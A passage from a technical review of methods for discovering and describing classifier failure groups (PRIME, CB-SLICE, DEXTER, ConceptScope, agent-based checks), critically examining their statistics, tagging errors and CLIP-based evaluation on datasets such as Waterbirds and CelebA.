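A developer can also combine information from several groups, for example by merging words with similar meanings. If no caption contained more than one of the words "forest", "woods", "tree" and "branch", their smallest possible subgroups would add up to 47 images with 23 correct answers. The accuracy would be 49%, with an interval from about 34% to 64%. This is clearly below the class accuracy of 75.6%, while the accuracy for "forest" alone was not. However, the merged group has a vaguer name, and a developer who decides what to merge after seeing the accuracies is again choosing and testing on the same images.

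The other way is to keep the groups separate but pull each accuracy towards that of the class, with small groups moving furthest. A simple version adds m imaginary images to each group, classified at the class accuracy a:

adjusted accuracy = (k + m · a) / (n + m)

With m = 10 and a = 0.756, 0 out of 2 for "area" becomes 63%, and 5 out of 14 for "branch" becomes 52%. "Branch" is now the weaker group, which is more sensible given how little is known about "area". Ideally, m is chosen based on the data. It should be small if accuracies differ widely between large groups.

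This adjustment needs a stable set of groups to estimate how much accuracy varies between them. *GH-ESD* makes a similar objection to Bayesian corrections, which it considers incompatible with hypotheses that a model generates freely. Pooling also hides some real failures. If the classifier always fails on a feature that appears in only two images, the adjusted accuracy will still be 63%, and the developer will need more images to detect the failure.

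## PRIME and a user study: do the names fit the images?

The methods described so far start from the errors and then look for words that fit them. *PRIME* (Rezaei, Saberi and colleagues, 2023) reverses the order. It tags every image of a class with words, whether or not the classifier got it right, and then searches for combinations of tags on which accuracy falls. Each group of images therefore has a description from the start. The group also includes the correctly classified images that share the description, so its accuracy is not distorted by selecting for errors.

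### Tagging first, then searching

The words, called tags, come from the Recognize Anything Model (RAM), which was trained on images and captions to list what a picture contains. For a photograph of a fox, the tags might include "orange", "grass", "walking" and "zoo". For each class, Rezaei and colleagues collect the tags and discard the rare ones, which leaves about 100.

PRIME then tries every combination of up to four tags. Let S be a combination of n tags, A_S the classifier's accuracy on the images of the class that have all of them, and A_c its accuracy on the whole class. PRIME reports S if it meets three conditions:

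- **Size:** at least s images have all the tags in S.
- **Drop:** A_S ≤ A_c − a, so accuracy is at least a points below that of the class.
- **No redundant tag:** removing any one tag from S gives a group whose accuracy is at least bₙ points higher than A_S.

The researchers generally set bₙ to 10 points for two tags, 5 for three and 2.5 for four. If the classifier is right on 55% of images tagged "black" and "branch", PRIME can add "leaf" only if accuracy on images with all three tags is 50% or lower.

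PRIME filters out generic words without a subtraction step, because a tag that fits every image of the class produces no drop in accuracy. But it only uses tags that are present, so it cannot report that something is missing, such as the water in a waterbird image.

The main test used Living17, a set of 88,400 ImageNet pictures of animals in 17 broad classes. With a minimum size of 30 images and a minimum drop of 30 points, the search took under five minutes and returned 132 combinations. Of these, 36 had one tag, 68 had two, 24 had three and 4 had four.

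### Black apes hanging from branches

The classifier correctly classified 86.23% of Living17's ape images, but only 41.88% of those tagged "hang", "branch" and "black". Rezaei and colleagues also measured accuracy on images that the search had not used.

| Tags present | Accuracy on unseen images |
|---|---|
| hang, branch, black | 41.18% |
| hang, branch | 56.33% |
| hang, black | 56.25% |
| branch, black | 54.67% |
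| hang | 70.09% |
| branch | 69.23% |
| black | 73.21% |

The result on unseen data is very close to the original. This is partly luck, since an accuracy of 41.18% could come from as few as 17 images. Still, each tag makes the group harder to classify, and the group with all three tags is the hardest.

The combination may not be special, though. Taken one at a time, the three tags have accuracies 16, 17 and 13 points lower than the original class accuracy. These drops add up to 46 points, and the drop for all three together is 45, so the group seems to combine three separate difficulties. The tags also don't establish why the classifier fails. Black apes that hang from branches may mostly belong to a few species, such as gibbons, and the classifier may fail on those species wherever the animal is.

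It is also unclear whether "black" describes the animal. Rezaei and colleagues warn that an adjective may describe the background or another object, so they join the tags without grammar, as in "a photo of ape black branch".

### How well the groups held up

An exhaustive search needs a test on new images because it tries so many combinations. With 100 tags there are about 4.1 million combinations of up to four, although most have too few images to be considered. On Living17, 86% of the reported groups had a drop of at least 25 points on unseen images. On CelebA, where the classifier told young faces from old ones, 79% had a drop of at least 20 points.

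Stricter settings produced fewer groups, but those groups generalised better. A higher minimum size makes each group's measured accuracy more reliable, and a higher minimum drop in accuracy restricts the output to severe weaknesses. A developer who wants to find rare or mild weaknesses has to accept more false ones.

The drops in accuracy also shrank on new images, as expected for groups chosen for their low accuracy. The settings listed for all four datasets require a drop of at least 30 points on the images searched. On unseen images, the average drop for combinations of three tags was 34.8 points on Entity13 (another set of broad ImageNet classes), 26.8 on Living17, 23.4 on Waterbirds and 23.3 on CelebA.

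Domino's groups generalised less well in the same paper, but they were tested differently. The researchers found new images for PRIME's groups using the same tagger that had defined those groups. For Domino, they retrieved the images closest to each phrase in CLIP's embedding space, a method that often returns images that do not match the phrase.

### Errors in the tags

PRIME's descriptions can only be as accurate as its tagger, RAM. Rezaei and colleagues checked RAM on 100 pictures of butterflies and found an average precision of 86.9% and recall of 81.9%. If the mistakes were independent, about 66% of the images with three given tags would fit all three (0.869³), and the search would find about 55% of the images that do fit (0.819³). Butterflies may also be an easy case, since the classifier got almost all of them right.

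Some of the published groups show the problem. PRIME reports an accuracy of 28.57% on images in Living17's cat class tagged "bengal tiger" and "walk". RAM may have mistaken striped cats for tigers, or the class may contain mislabelled tigers, which the classifier may have been right not to label as cats.

On Waterbirds, the tags match the known weakness. The classifier was right on 33.0% of waterbirds but only 10.5% of those tagged "wood". For landbirds, the tag combinations include "black" with "sea", and "sea" with "sit" and "boat".

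### Distances in CLIP's space

Rezaei and colleagues argue that methods like Domino give poor descriptions because images with the same attributes can lie far apart in CLIP's space. They tested this on CelebA, which labels 40 attributes per face. Two faces that shared at least five attributes were farther apart in CLIP's space than two faces drawn at random 34% of the time. This fell to 25% for faces that shared at least seven. If shared attributes had no effect on distance, both figures would be 50%.

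In a related test, the researchers took the 50 images nearest to a randomly chosen face. On average, 2.9 attributes were common to at least 80% of these images. When they chose 50 images by their labels instead, the images shared 7.6 attributes. This is the maximum for any choice of 50 images, so a method that did not use the labels would probably fall short of it.

These results are a good reason not to assume that a cluster has a single meaning. They are much weaker evidence against methods that use a direction, such as failure directions or the difference score. A distance adds up every way in which two images differ, so it can hide an attribute that is easy to find along one direction. Suppose image vectors have 512 independent coordinates, each with a standard deviation of 1, and wearing glasses shifts one coordinate by 4. The squared distance between two faces averages 1,024 if both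 wear glasses and 1,040 if only one does, with a standard deviation of about 65 for both. Two faces with glasses would be farther apart than a mixed pair about 43% of the time. Yet a flat boundary halfway between the two groups' averages on the shifted coordinate would sort 97.7% of the faces correctly.

### CLIP as the judge of descriptions

Rezaei and colleagues consider human assessment impractical for large comparisons, so they score descriptions with three measures based on CLIP similarity, following the idea of Hessel and colleagues' caption metric, CLIPScore. The first is the average similarity between a description and the images in its group. The second is the standard deviation of those similarities, which should be low if the images all fit equally well. The third is the AUROC for separating images in the group from random images of the same class outside it.

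PRIME did better than Domino on all three measures. Some examples clearly show the difference, such as Domino's phrases "a photo of the titanic sinking" and "a photo of oil shale" for foxes. But the measures are less informative than they seem.

Every PRIME description contains the class name, which raises its similarity to nearly every image of the class. Domino subtracts the class average to avoid rewarding this, so comparing raw similarities penalises Domino for that choice. A low standard deviation is also ambiguous, because a phrase that fits none of the images can have uniformly low similarities. The AUROC is the best of the three measures, since the class name has little effect on it when all the images come from one class.

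Even the AUROC relies on CLIP to check a tagger that also learned from images and captions, so the two models may share mistakes.

Descriptions with several tags are especially hard for CLIP to judge. *CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally* (2025) tested whether CLIP scores a correct text, such as "orange square and blue triangle", higher than the same text with the colours swapped. The correct text scored higher 50% to 56% of the time on three datasets, where guessing would give 50%. CLIP's score is therefore not a reliable guide to whether the ape or the branch is black. Lu and colleagues also note that CLIP's training makes descriptions compete even when several are true, and that a single vector for the whole image loses local detail.

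None of the three measures uses the classifier's answers, so a description could get excellent scores for a group that the classifier always gets right. Only the drop in accuracy on unseen images tests whether the description points to a weakness.

The failure directions method scored slightly better than PRIME on CelebA. Rezaei and colleagues note that the captions used for failure directions on that dataset came from a detailed, hand-made list of words.

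### Other attribute-first methods

CLIP can also do the tagging. In *Detecting Systematic Weaknesses in Vision Models along Predefined Human-Understandable Dimensions*, Gannamaneni, Rao and colleagues (2025) used it to tag all 202,599 faces in CelebA with attributes chosen in advance. They then looked for weaknesses in a classifier that was meant to recognise each face as a person but often answered "artifact" instead, probably because of hats. CelebA's own labels show how far CLIP's tagging mistakes distorted the measured error rates.

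| Combination | Error rate with CLIP's tags | After correction | Error rate with true labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hat, female | 38% | 61% | 69% |
| Hat, no beard | 33% | 69% | 51% |

CLIP gave 7,393 faces the tags for a woman in a hat, but only 2,947 faces had both labels, so at least 60% of the tagged faces were wrongly tagged. These images were easier and hid much of the classifier's weakness. The correction uses the tagger's precision, which the researchers estimated by checking 60 images per attribute. It assumes that the classifier does equally well on correctly and incorrectly tagged images that share an attribute. This is not always true, and the correction overshot by 18 points for hats without beards.

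Before the correction, the method ranked the combination of a hat and pale skin highest. CLIP recognises pale skin poorly, so the corrected method discarded this combination as unreliable.

*HiBug2* (Chen, Zhao and Xu, 2025) uses GPT to propose the attributes as well as assign the tags. The prompts cover the main object, the background and the image as a whole, including its sharpness and lighting. The search skips any combination of tags with fewer than ten images, along with every longer combination that contains it, since adding a tag can't make a group larger. This made the search for combinations of four attributes about 510 times faster than brute force.

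Their main practical result was improving a classifier of five kinds of bear, which had an accuracy of 78.0%. Adding 500 training images chosen from its weakest groups raised this to 83.9%, while adding 500 random images raised it to 81.7%. Images chosen with HiBug, an earlier version of the method, gave 83.2%. The descriptions are useful for choosing data, but most of the gain came from having more data.

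The same classifier's accuracy was at least 20 points below average on 1,086 combinations of three attributes. No developer can act on that many names, and some probably arose by chance, since groups could be as small as ten images. Chen and colleagues argue that a few wrong tags hardly change a group's average accuracy. That is true for large groups with an accurate tagger, but in a group of ten, one wrongly tagged image can change the accuracy by about 10 points. Gannamaneni and colleagues show how large the effect can be with a poor tagger.

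Chen and colleagues also compared the weakest tenth of the groups across models. The overlap averaged 86% for four object detectors and 31% for three classifiers. The detectors' weakest groups are therefore mostly images that are hard for all four, and their names give little information about what any one detector learned.

Separate tags also cannot express relations. *GH-ESD* instead uses whole phrases, such as "bicycle partially occluded by a person", and compared its method with HiBug2 on weaknesses that experts had defined. HiBug2 returned 3,666 combinations, of which 36% were related to one of these weaknesses. The combinations covered 71% of the weaknesses. *GH-ESD* returned 102 phrases, of which 74% were related, and they covered 90% of the weaknesses. A language model judged which descriptions were related, and the benchmark comes from the same team as the *GH-ESD* method.

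### Asking people instead

In the study by Johnson and colleagues, also discussed in the section on Domino, 15 computer science students wrote the descriptions. The classifier could detect many kinds of object in COCO photographs, of which the study used five: airplanes, trains, giraffes, skis and broccoli.

The study used 60 groups, with 20 from Domino, 20 from PlaneSpot and 20 random samples of errors as a baseline. PlaneSpot, a method by Plumb and colleagues, clusters the classifier's own vectors together with its confidence. Each participant described 12 groups without knowing which method had produced them. Three participants described each group, which gave 180 descriptions.

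For each group, participants saw the top 20 images, with the errors outlined in red. They wrote one description of where they thought the classifier failed, marked the images that fitted it and rated how hard the group was to describe. They also saw 40 random images of the same kind of object, so they knew what ordinary examples looked like.

The researchers then tested each description on a new sample of images. They ranked the images of the class by CLIP similarity to the description, looked through the 80 closest and kept up to 40 that fitted. They wrote down rules for what counted as a fit. For "people feeding a giraffe", for example, the image had to show a person, and either the person had to be holding food or the giraffe had to have some in its mouth. The labellers did not know which method a description came from or how the classifier had done on the images.

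A description counted as correct if the classifier's accuracy on the matching images was at least 20 points lower than on the 100 images closest to a plain phrase such as "a photo of broccoli". This comparison partly cancels CLIP's bias toward clear, easy pictures. The researchers found at least 15 matching images for 136 of the 180 descriptions and left out the other 44.

| Source of the group | Images that fitted the description, out of 20 | Correct, main test | Correct, compared with the whole class | Correct, contrastive ranking |
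|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random errors | 8.8 | 35% | 20% | 48% |
| PlaneSpot | 12.8 | 49% | 41% | 67% |
| Domino | 12.9 | 73% | 53% | 89% |
| All | – | 51% | 37% | 68% |

In the main test, about half the descriptions were correct. Domino's groups led to correct descriptions about twice as often as random errors did, which was a statistically significant difference. PlaneSpot did not differ significantly from the baseline. The significance tests treat the descriptions as independent, although each group and each participant contributed several, so the true uncertainty is probably larger.

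The last two columns show how much the share of descriptions judged correct depends on the check. Comparing the same images with the whole class lowered the share to 37%, because the classifier usually does worse on the whole class than on the images CLIP ranks first. Using contrastive ranking instead of plain similarity raised it to 68%. The order of the three sources stayed the same, so the comparison between methods is much more reliable than any single percentage.

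### A coherent group is not a failing description

About 13 of 20 images fitted the description in both Domino's and PlaneSpot's groups, but 73% of the descriptions were correct for one method and 49% for the other. Across both methods, the number of fitting images had almost no correlation with whether the description was correct (0.06). When at least 15 of the 20 images fitted, 60% of the descriptions were correct, compared with 61% overall.

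Coherence is the share of the group's images that fit the description. Correctness depends on how often the classifier is wrong across all the images that fit the description, including those outside the group. A group can therefore score highly on coherence while leaving out most of the correctly classified images that also fit the description, as in the earlier example of zebras with people.

The caption "a woman sitting on a chair holding a broom", from Gao and colleagues' test of automatic captions, describes a clear kind of picture, but their stronger classifier failed on only 10% of new images that matched it. The caption therefore does not name a group on which the classifier usually fails. It may still point to somewhat harder pictures, since the average failure rate was 1.33% for plain photographs of the objects they tested.

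PRIME avoids this mistake because it measures accuracy on every image with the given tags. Its main risk is that the tags are wrong. The students in the study by Johnson and colleagues could see what the pictures showed, but they saw only 20 and had to guess how the classifier did on the rest.

They also disagreed about what they saw. All three participants gave equivalent descriptions for only 25% of Domino's and PlaneSpot's groups, and all three descriptions differed for 30%. One group they agreed on showed broccoli on pizza. Several participants asked to see more images, and one wanted to retrieve new pictures while writing to test the description.

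## CB-SLICE: taking the names from the classifier's own concepts

Most of the methods described so far take the names for errors from CLIP or another outside model, so a name can fit the errors without being what the classifier responds to. In CB-SLICE, Konforti and colleagues avoid this problem by using a different kind of classifier, which computes every prediction from a list of named concepts. The names for its errors can then come from that list.

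### Concept bottleneck models

A classifier of this kind, called a concept bottleneck model, has two stages. A concept encoder turns the picture into a list of probabilities, one for each concept, such as "black bill" or "lake". A label predictor then computes the class from this list alone. Training requires concept labels as well as class labels. For Waterbirds, Konforti and colleagues used 112 labelled attributes of the birds and added four concepts for the backgrounds.

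The class depends only on the list, so a developer can change one entry and recompute the class. This is called an intervention. If the model mistakes a landbird for a waterbird, and changing "medium size" from yes to no corrects the answer, then the prediction depended on that entry, whatever the picture shows.

The list can contain information that its names don't describe. For example, a probability of 0.71 instead of 0.62 for "black bill" might encode something about the background. To limit this, Konforti and colleagues gave the label predictor only yes/no values. They tested a sequential version of the model, training the encoder first and then the label predictor, and a joint version, training both together.

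### From concepts to named groups

CB-SLICE works only with misclassified held-out images. It first looks for the concepts whose alteration most changes the prediction. Let ĉᵢ be the encoder's probability for concept i, ŷ the predicted class probabilities, and ŷ(i=0) and ŷ(i=1) the class probabilities after setting the concept to no or yes. The score is

Tᵢ = (1 − ĉᵢ) · KL(ŷ(i=0) ‖ ŷ) + ĉᵢ · KL(ŷ(i=1) ‖ ŷ)

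The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one set of probabilities is from another and is zero when they are equal. For each class, CB-SLICE averages each concept's score over the errors and keeps the ten concepts with the highest averages.

When the label predictor receives only yes/no values, one of the two terms is always zero, since setting a concept to the value it already has changes nothing. The score is then the divergence caused by reversing the concept, multiplied by the encoder's probability for the opposite value. A confident mistake about an important concept can therefore rank low. Suppose reversing "medium size" would give a divergence of 2.0, but the encoder gives its answer a probability of 95%. The score is 0.05 × 2.0 = 0.10. A concept with a divergence of only 0.5 and a probability of 60% scores higher, at 0.40 × 0.5 = 0.20.

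The second step clusters the errors with a Gaussian mixture, as Domino does, but uses the encoder's outputs for the selected concepts instead of CLIP's vectors. The fit also favors groups whose members share both true and predicted concepts. For example, one group might contain small birds that the encoder classifies as medium-sized.

To name a group, CB-SLICE alters each concept in turn and measures how much the images' probability of belonging to the group changes. The concepts with the largest average change become the keywords. Each keyword includes the encoder's prediction of whether the concept was present or absent, and the concept labels show whether that prediction was right.

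Names taken from the classifier's own concepts can help show whether an error came from the encoder or the label predictor, which CLIP's names can't do. If a keyword is wrong, the encoder misread the picture. In a test where the model had to add two handwritten digits, it read the right-hand 3 as a 2 and output 5 instead of 6. If all the keywords are right, the label predictor probably mishandled a rare combination. In CelebA, blond hair without a big nose occurs in about 1.5% of men but 22% of women, and the model misclassified such men.

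The naming step measures changes in group membership, though, not in the predicted class. A more direct test of a keyword would be to correct that concept in every image of the group and count how many predictions become right.

### What the scores compare

Konforti and colleagues compared CB-SLICE with Domino and other methods on four datasets with known weak slices. In MetaShift, the slices are cats outdoors and dogs indoors. MNIST-Sum is the digit task. The table gives precision-at-10, averaged over five runs.

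| Dataset | Domino, sequential | CB-SLICE, sequential | Domino, joint | CB-SLICE, joint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 0.72 | 0.78 | 0.62 | 0.83 |
| CelebA | 0.63 | 0.92 | 0.64 | 0.84 |
| MetaShift | 0.70 | 0.82 | 0.86 | 0.91 |
| MNIST-Sum | 0.44 | 0.95 | 0.41 | 1.00 |

CB-SLICE scored higher than Domino in every case. Its lead on Waterbirds with the sequential model is small relative to the variation between runs, as its score had a standard deviation of 0.07.

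The Waterbirds comparison also gives CB-SLICE some advantages. The researchers used a validation set with the same imbalance as the training set, and the joint model's reported accuracies imply about 95 errors.

| Group | Images | Accuracy | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 2,722 | 99.7% | about 8 |
| Landbird on water | 155 | 80.6% | 30 |
| Waterbird on land | 44 | 63.6% | 16 |
| Waterbird on water | 775 | 94.7% | 41 |

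CB-SLICE divided these errors into ten groups, so the top ten images of a typical group make up nearly the whole group. Domino had to sort all 3,696 images into four groups. The researchers chose that number with a general clustering criterion instead of using Domino's usual 25. The measure matches each weak slice to its best group, so ten groups offer more chances of a good match than four.

Sorting the errors by true class, without clustering, would give an expected score of just over 0.5, because about 79% of the misclassified landbirds are on water and 28% of the misclassified waterbirds are on land. CB-SLICE's score of 0.83 is well above that baseline, so its clustering does help, but Domino's 0.62 is not far above it.

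CB-SLICE has a wider lead on a second measure, the share of a whole group that belongs to the matching slice, scoring 0.76 to Domino's 0.24. Domino was unlikely to score well on this measure because its groups contain 924 images on average. A group of that size that included all 44 waterbirds on land would still score below 0.05 for that slice.

### "Native", "man" and the size of a bird

The evidence that CB-SLICE gives better names consists of examples. In one, the model misclassified a group of women as men. Bias-to-Text, which scores caption keywords by a difference in CLIP similarity, attributed the errors to "native", and Domino attributed them to "man". Konforti and colleagues warn that such explanations can mislead attempts to fix the model and perpetuate existing inequalities.

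Both names are bad descriptions, but the comparison was uneven. The researchers applied both methods to groups that CB-SLICE had formed, and they wrote Domino's list of possible names themselves. The list paired every attribute with "male" and with "female", so any name Domino produced would include a sex. CB-SLICE couldn't have produced "man", because sex was the class to predict and therefore not one of its concepts.

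"Man" may also carry some information about the errors. The joint model recognised 98.2% of women wearing lipstick and 70.7% of those without. These figures suggest the opposite of the paper's text, which lists women with heavy makeup as a weak slice. If CLIP scores women without makeup as more similar to "male", the word would separate the errors from the successes but describe them falsely, much as "young woman" did for misclassified old faces.

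In another example, the model mistook landbirds for waterbirds. CB-SLICE traced these errors mainly to the concept "medium size", which the encoder had wrongly predicted. About 94% of the images labelled medium-sized show waterbirds, and nearly all of those with a lake background do. Konforti and colleagues add that the model classified about 80% of landbirds on water correctly, so the background alone does not determine whether it fails.

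The background still matters a great deal, since the error rate for landbirds is 19.4% on water and 0.3% on land. Size and background may be parts of one explanation. The encoder processes the whole image, and most of the medium-sized birds in its training data were waterbirds on water, so it may predict "medium size" partly from the water. Intervening on the concept shows that the label predictor used it, but not why the encoder predicted it. Pasting the same bird onto land and checking whether "medium size" disappears would help answer that.

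The method's main drawback is that it needs concept labels and can only name what has been labelled. In Waterbirds, the labels included the backgrounds that the researchers knew were the problem. For MetaShift, the researchers used CLIP to label the concepts, which can bring CLIP's biases back through the training data.

A developer also has to train a special model, whose errors may differ from those of the classifier they want to understand. An ordinary network correctly classified 75.0% of the waterbirds on land, compared with 63.6% for the joint bottleneck model and 47.7% for the sequential one. Konforti and colleagues note that researchers can build bottleneck models on top of existing networks, which would reduce this problem.

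### Concepts inside an existing classifier

Other methods look for concepts in a classifier that has already been trained. The method in *Bias Leaves a Gradient Trail* (Vitry, Edgeworth and colleagues, 2026) needs only class labels. It cuts images into patches, records the classifier's internal activations and breaks these down into ten recurring components per class. For each misclassified image, it then shifts the activations one step in the direction that reduces the error and records which components switch on or off.

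When a waterbird in a forest is mistaken for a landbird, the image already has the features of a waterbird, so the step that corrects the error should mostly add the missing water. For a landbird mistaken for a waterbird, the step should remove water. A component's bias score is the average of how often the step adds it to missed members of the class and how often the step removes it from images wrongly assigned to the class. On Waterbirds, components scoring above 0.55 responded mainly to background.

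Suppressing the top-ranked components, without retraining the classifier, raised its accuracy on the worst group by up to 10.4 percentage points on CelebA and 17.9 on Waterbirds, which is good evidence that the classifier used those components. But the method returns example patches instead of words, so someone still has to name what the patches show. On CelebA, the components matched the labelled gender only weakly.

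*RAVL* (Varma, Delbrouck and colleagues, 2024) also uses the model under study, which must be a CLIP-type model. It divides each misclassified image into regions and finds the region the model scores highest for the wrong class. In 654 tests with planted correlations, its mean precision-at-10 was 61.8%, compared with 21.2% for random choice, 20.1% for failure directions and 17.1% for Domino. The task was to find the image feature responsible for the errors, whereas Domino and failure directions were designed to rank whole images.

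*LADDER* gets words from an ordinary classifier by training a map from the classifier's internal vectors to CLIP's image vectors. It subtracts the average vector for the errors from the average vector for the successes and retrieves the captions closest to the difference. For waterbirds, these captions mention the ocean, docks and boats. GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI, reads the captions and proposes attributes that the classifier may need. The names therefore describe what the errors lack. *LADDER* then compares accuracy with and without each attribute, but it uses CLIP similarity to decide which images have the attribute.

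### DEXTER: words that produce the class

*DEXTER* (Carnemolla, Pennisi and colleagues, 2025) finds its words without a dataset. The language model BERT fills the blank in "a picture of a ___", the image generator Stable Diffusion draws the completed phrase, and the classifier scores the picture for a chosen class. The method repeatedly adjusts a small vector that steers BERT towards words whose pictures score higher.

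| Class | Words found |
|---|---|
| Landbird | fence, woods, jungle, backyard |
| Waterbird | seas, sea, lake, harbor |
| Blond hair | woman, person, head, girl |

These words describe what leads the classifier to predict a class, so a developer has to infer where it will fail. "Sea" suggests errors on waterbirds shown away from water. "Fence" and "backyard" don't name any of the dataset's backgrounds, which suggests that the method can reveal how a classifier responds to unfamiliar scenes. But "person" and "head" fit every picture in CelebA, so a comparison with the errors would have removed them.

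CLIP is still used in Stable Diffusion's text encoder, and Carnemolla and colleagues use CLIP similarity to sort the dataset's images by the words. Retraining with the resulting groups gave a worst-group accuracy of 90.5% on Waterbirds and 91.3% on CelebA, about the same as with Bias-to-Text's keywords.

A separate experiment came closer to testing causes. For 30 ImageNet classes, a language model wrote a report on what the classifier seemed to use, and the researchers extracted the most important visual cue from each report. For each class, they generated 100 pictures from a plain prompt and 100 from a prompt with the cue added. The classifier recognised the intended class in 64.7% of the plain pictures and 81.1% of those with the cue. The rate rose for 20 classes, stayed the same for seven and fell for three. For rifles, adding "individuals in dark clothing" lowered it by 17 percentage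 points.

The average gain is statistically clear, but it has two possible explanations. For example, the rate for "space bar" rose from 6% to 57%. The classifier may need to see the rest of a keyboard, or the generator may have failed to draw a space bar until the prompt gave it more context. Checking whether the object appears in both sets of pictures would distinguish between these explanations. The seven unchanged classes provide no evidence for either, because the classifier already recognised every plain picture in those classes.

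### ConceptScope: naming what a dataset contains

*ConceptScope* (Choi and Lim, 2025) looks for possible causes of errors in the training data. It uses a sparse autoencoder, a small network that learns to rebuild each CLIP vector from a few directions chosen out of many thousands. Each direction tends to respond to one recognisable thing, such as a beach. GPT-4o names each direction based on the images that activate it most.

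The method then tests whether the concept is necessary for a class. It hides the part of the image where the concept appears, or shows only that part, and measures the change in CLIP's confidence in the class. A concept counts as a bias if it is unnecessary for the class but unusually strong in its images. For example, about 75% of ImageNet's leatherback turtles are on beaches and only 15% are underwater.

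On NICO++, where each class has several weak slices, ConceptScope's precision-at-10 in finding images with the right spurious attribute was 73% to 74%, compared with 24% for Domino. Domino scored 90% on Waterbirds in the same comparison, far above its scores in Konforti and colleagues' tests, so results from different set-ups can't be compared directly.

Developers can use ConceptScope to find biases in a dataset before they train a classifier. But a beach bias in the data doesn't show that a particular classifier relies on beaches, and the masking test measures CLIP's confidence rather than the classifier's. Measuring the classifier's confidence on the same masked images would test the classifier itself.

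### Language models that propose and test names

Language models can suggest explanations that no one has listed in advance. *SPELUNKA* (2026) combines automatic captions with language models to find unexpected associations in CLIP-type models, without labelled subgroups. For models that locate objects, *GH-ESD* combines a language model's general knowledge of likely failures with descriptions of image regions. The suggestions from both methods still need to be tested, even when they are plausible.

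In *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent*, Li, Lopez Camuñas and colleagues (2025) let the language model run the tests too. Their agent can query the classifier, retrieve its highest-scoring images, and generate or edit pictures. Once it reaches a conclusion, a second copy of the model writes prompts for new pictures of the object with and without the proposed attribute. If the classifier's scores differ too little between the two sets, the agent revises its conclusion and tries again, usually for two to four rounds.

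The researchers tested the agent on 130 artificial models that each combined an object detector with a planted condition, such as a lower score for birds that aren't on a beach. The agent's descriptions predicted the models' behaviour better than those of agents that didn't check their conclusions. For strong conditions, another language model rated this agent's description as closer to the planted condition about 60% of the time.

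Ten further models had two conditions each. The agent found both conditions in four of the five models that required both, but in only one of the five that accepted either. When either condition is enough, a test of the first succeeds and gives the agent no reason to look for the second. The agent also did worse on conditions that contradict common associations, such as an apron detector that favours men. Li and colleagues suspect that the language model's biases limit what the agent tries. They used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, so newer models may do better.

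### Changing the picture to test a cause

Editing a picture and rerunning the classifier tests a proposed cause more directly. In this invented example, a developer cuts out the 53 misclassified forest birds from the earlier example, pastes each one onto three new backgrounds, and gets these results.

| New background | Birds now classified correctly |
|---|---|
| Another forest | 9 of 53 |
| Car park | 12 of 53 |
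| Lake | 41 of 53 |

The first row is a control, needed because all 53 pictures started as errors, so any change can only correct answers and some will become right by luck. The lake corrects 32 more birds than another forest does, so the background contributes to many of the errors. The car park corrects only three more than the other forest, which suggests that the errors come from the lack of water and not from trees in particular. Pasting correctly classified waterbirds from lakes into forests would test the same explanation in the other direction.

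Few real datasets come with cut-outs, so developers usually have to rely on image generators, which have learned correlations of their own. According to *Diffusion Counterfactual Generation with Semantic Abduction* (2025), even minor text-guided edits can change things the user didn't ask to change. *Counterfactual Visual Explanation via Causally-Guided Adversarial Steering* (2025) describes an earlier method that put dark patches on some women's chins when it was used to make faces older. The likely reason is that older men in the data more often had beards.

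In *Concept-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations with Diffusion Models* (2026), an edit towards "male" kept a person's long hair but removed their makeup. If a hair-colour classifier stopped recognising blond hair after such an edit, it might be responding to the missing makeup. A second edit that removes only the makeup would show how much of the change in the classifier's output is due to the makeup.

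Li and colleagues' agent generates new pictures with and without the attribute, which avoids the traces of editing but lets everything else vary. Averaging over many pictures removes random differences, but not those correlated with the attribute. For example, a generator that usually draws women with makeup will do so in every batch. Developers therefore need to check the generated pictures for other differences before concluding that the named attribute caused the effect.
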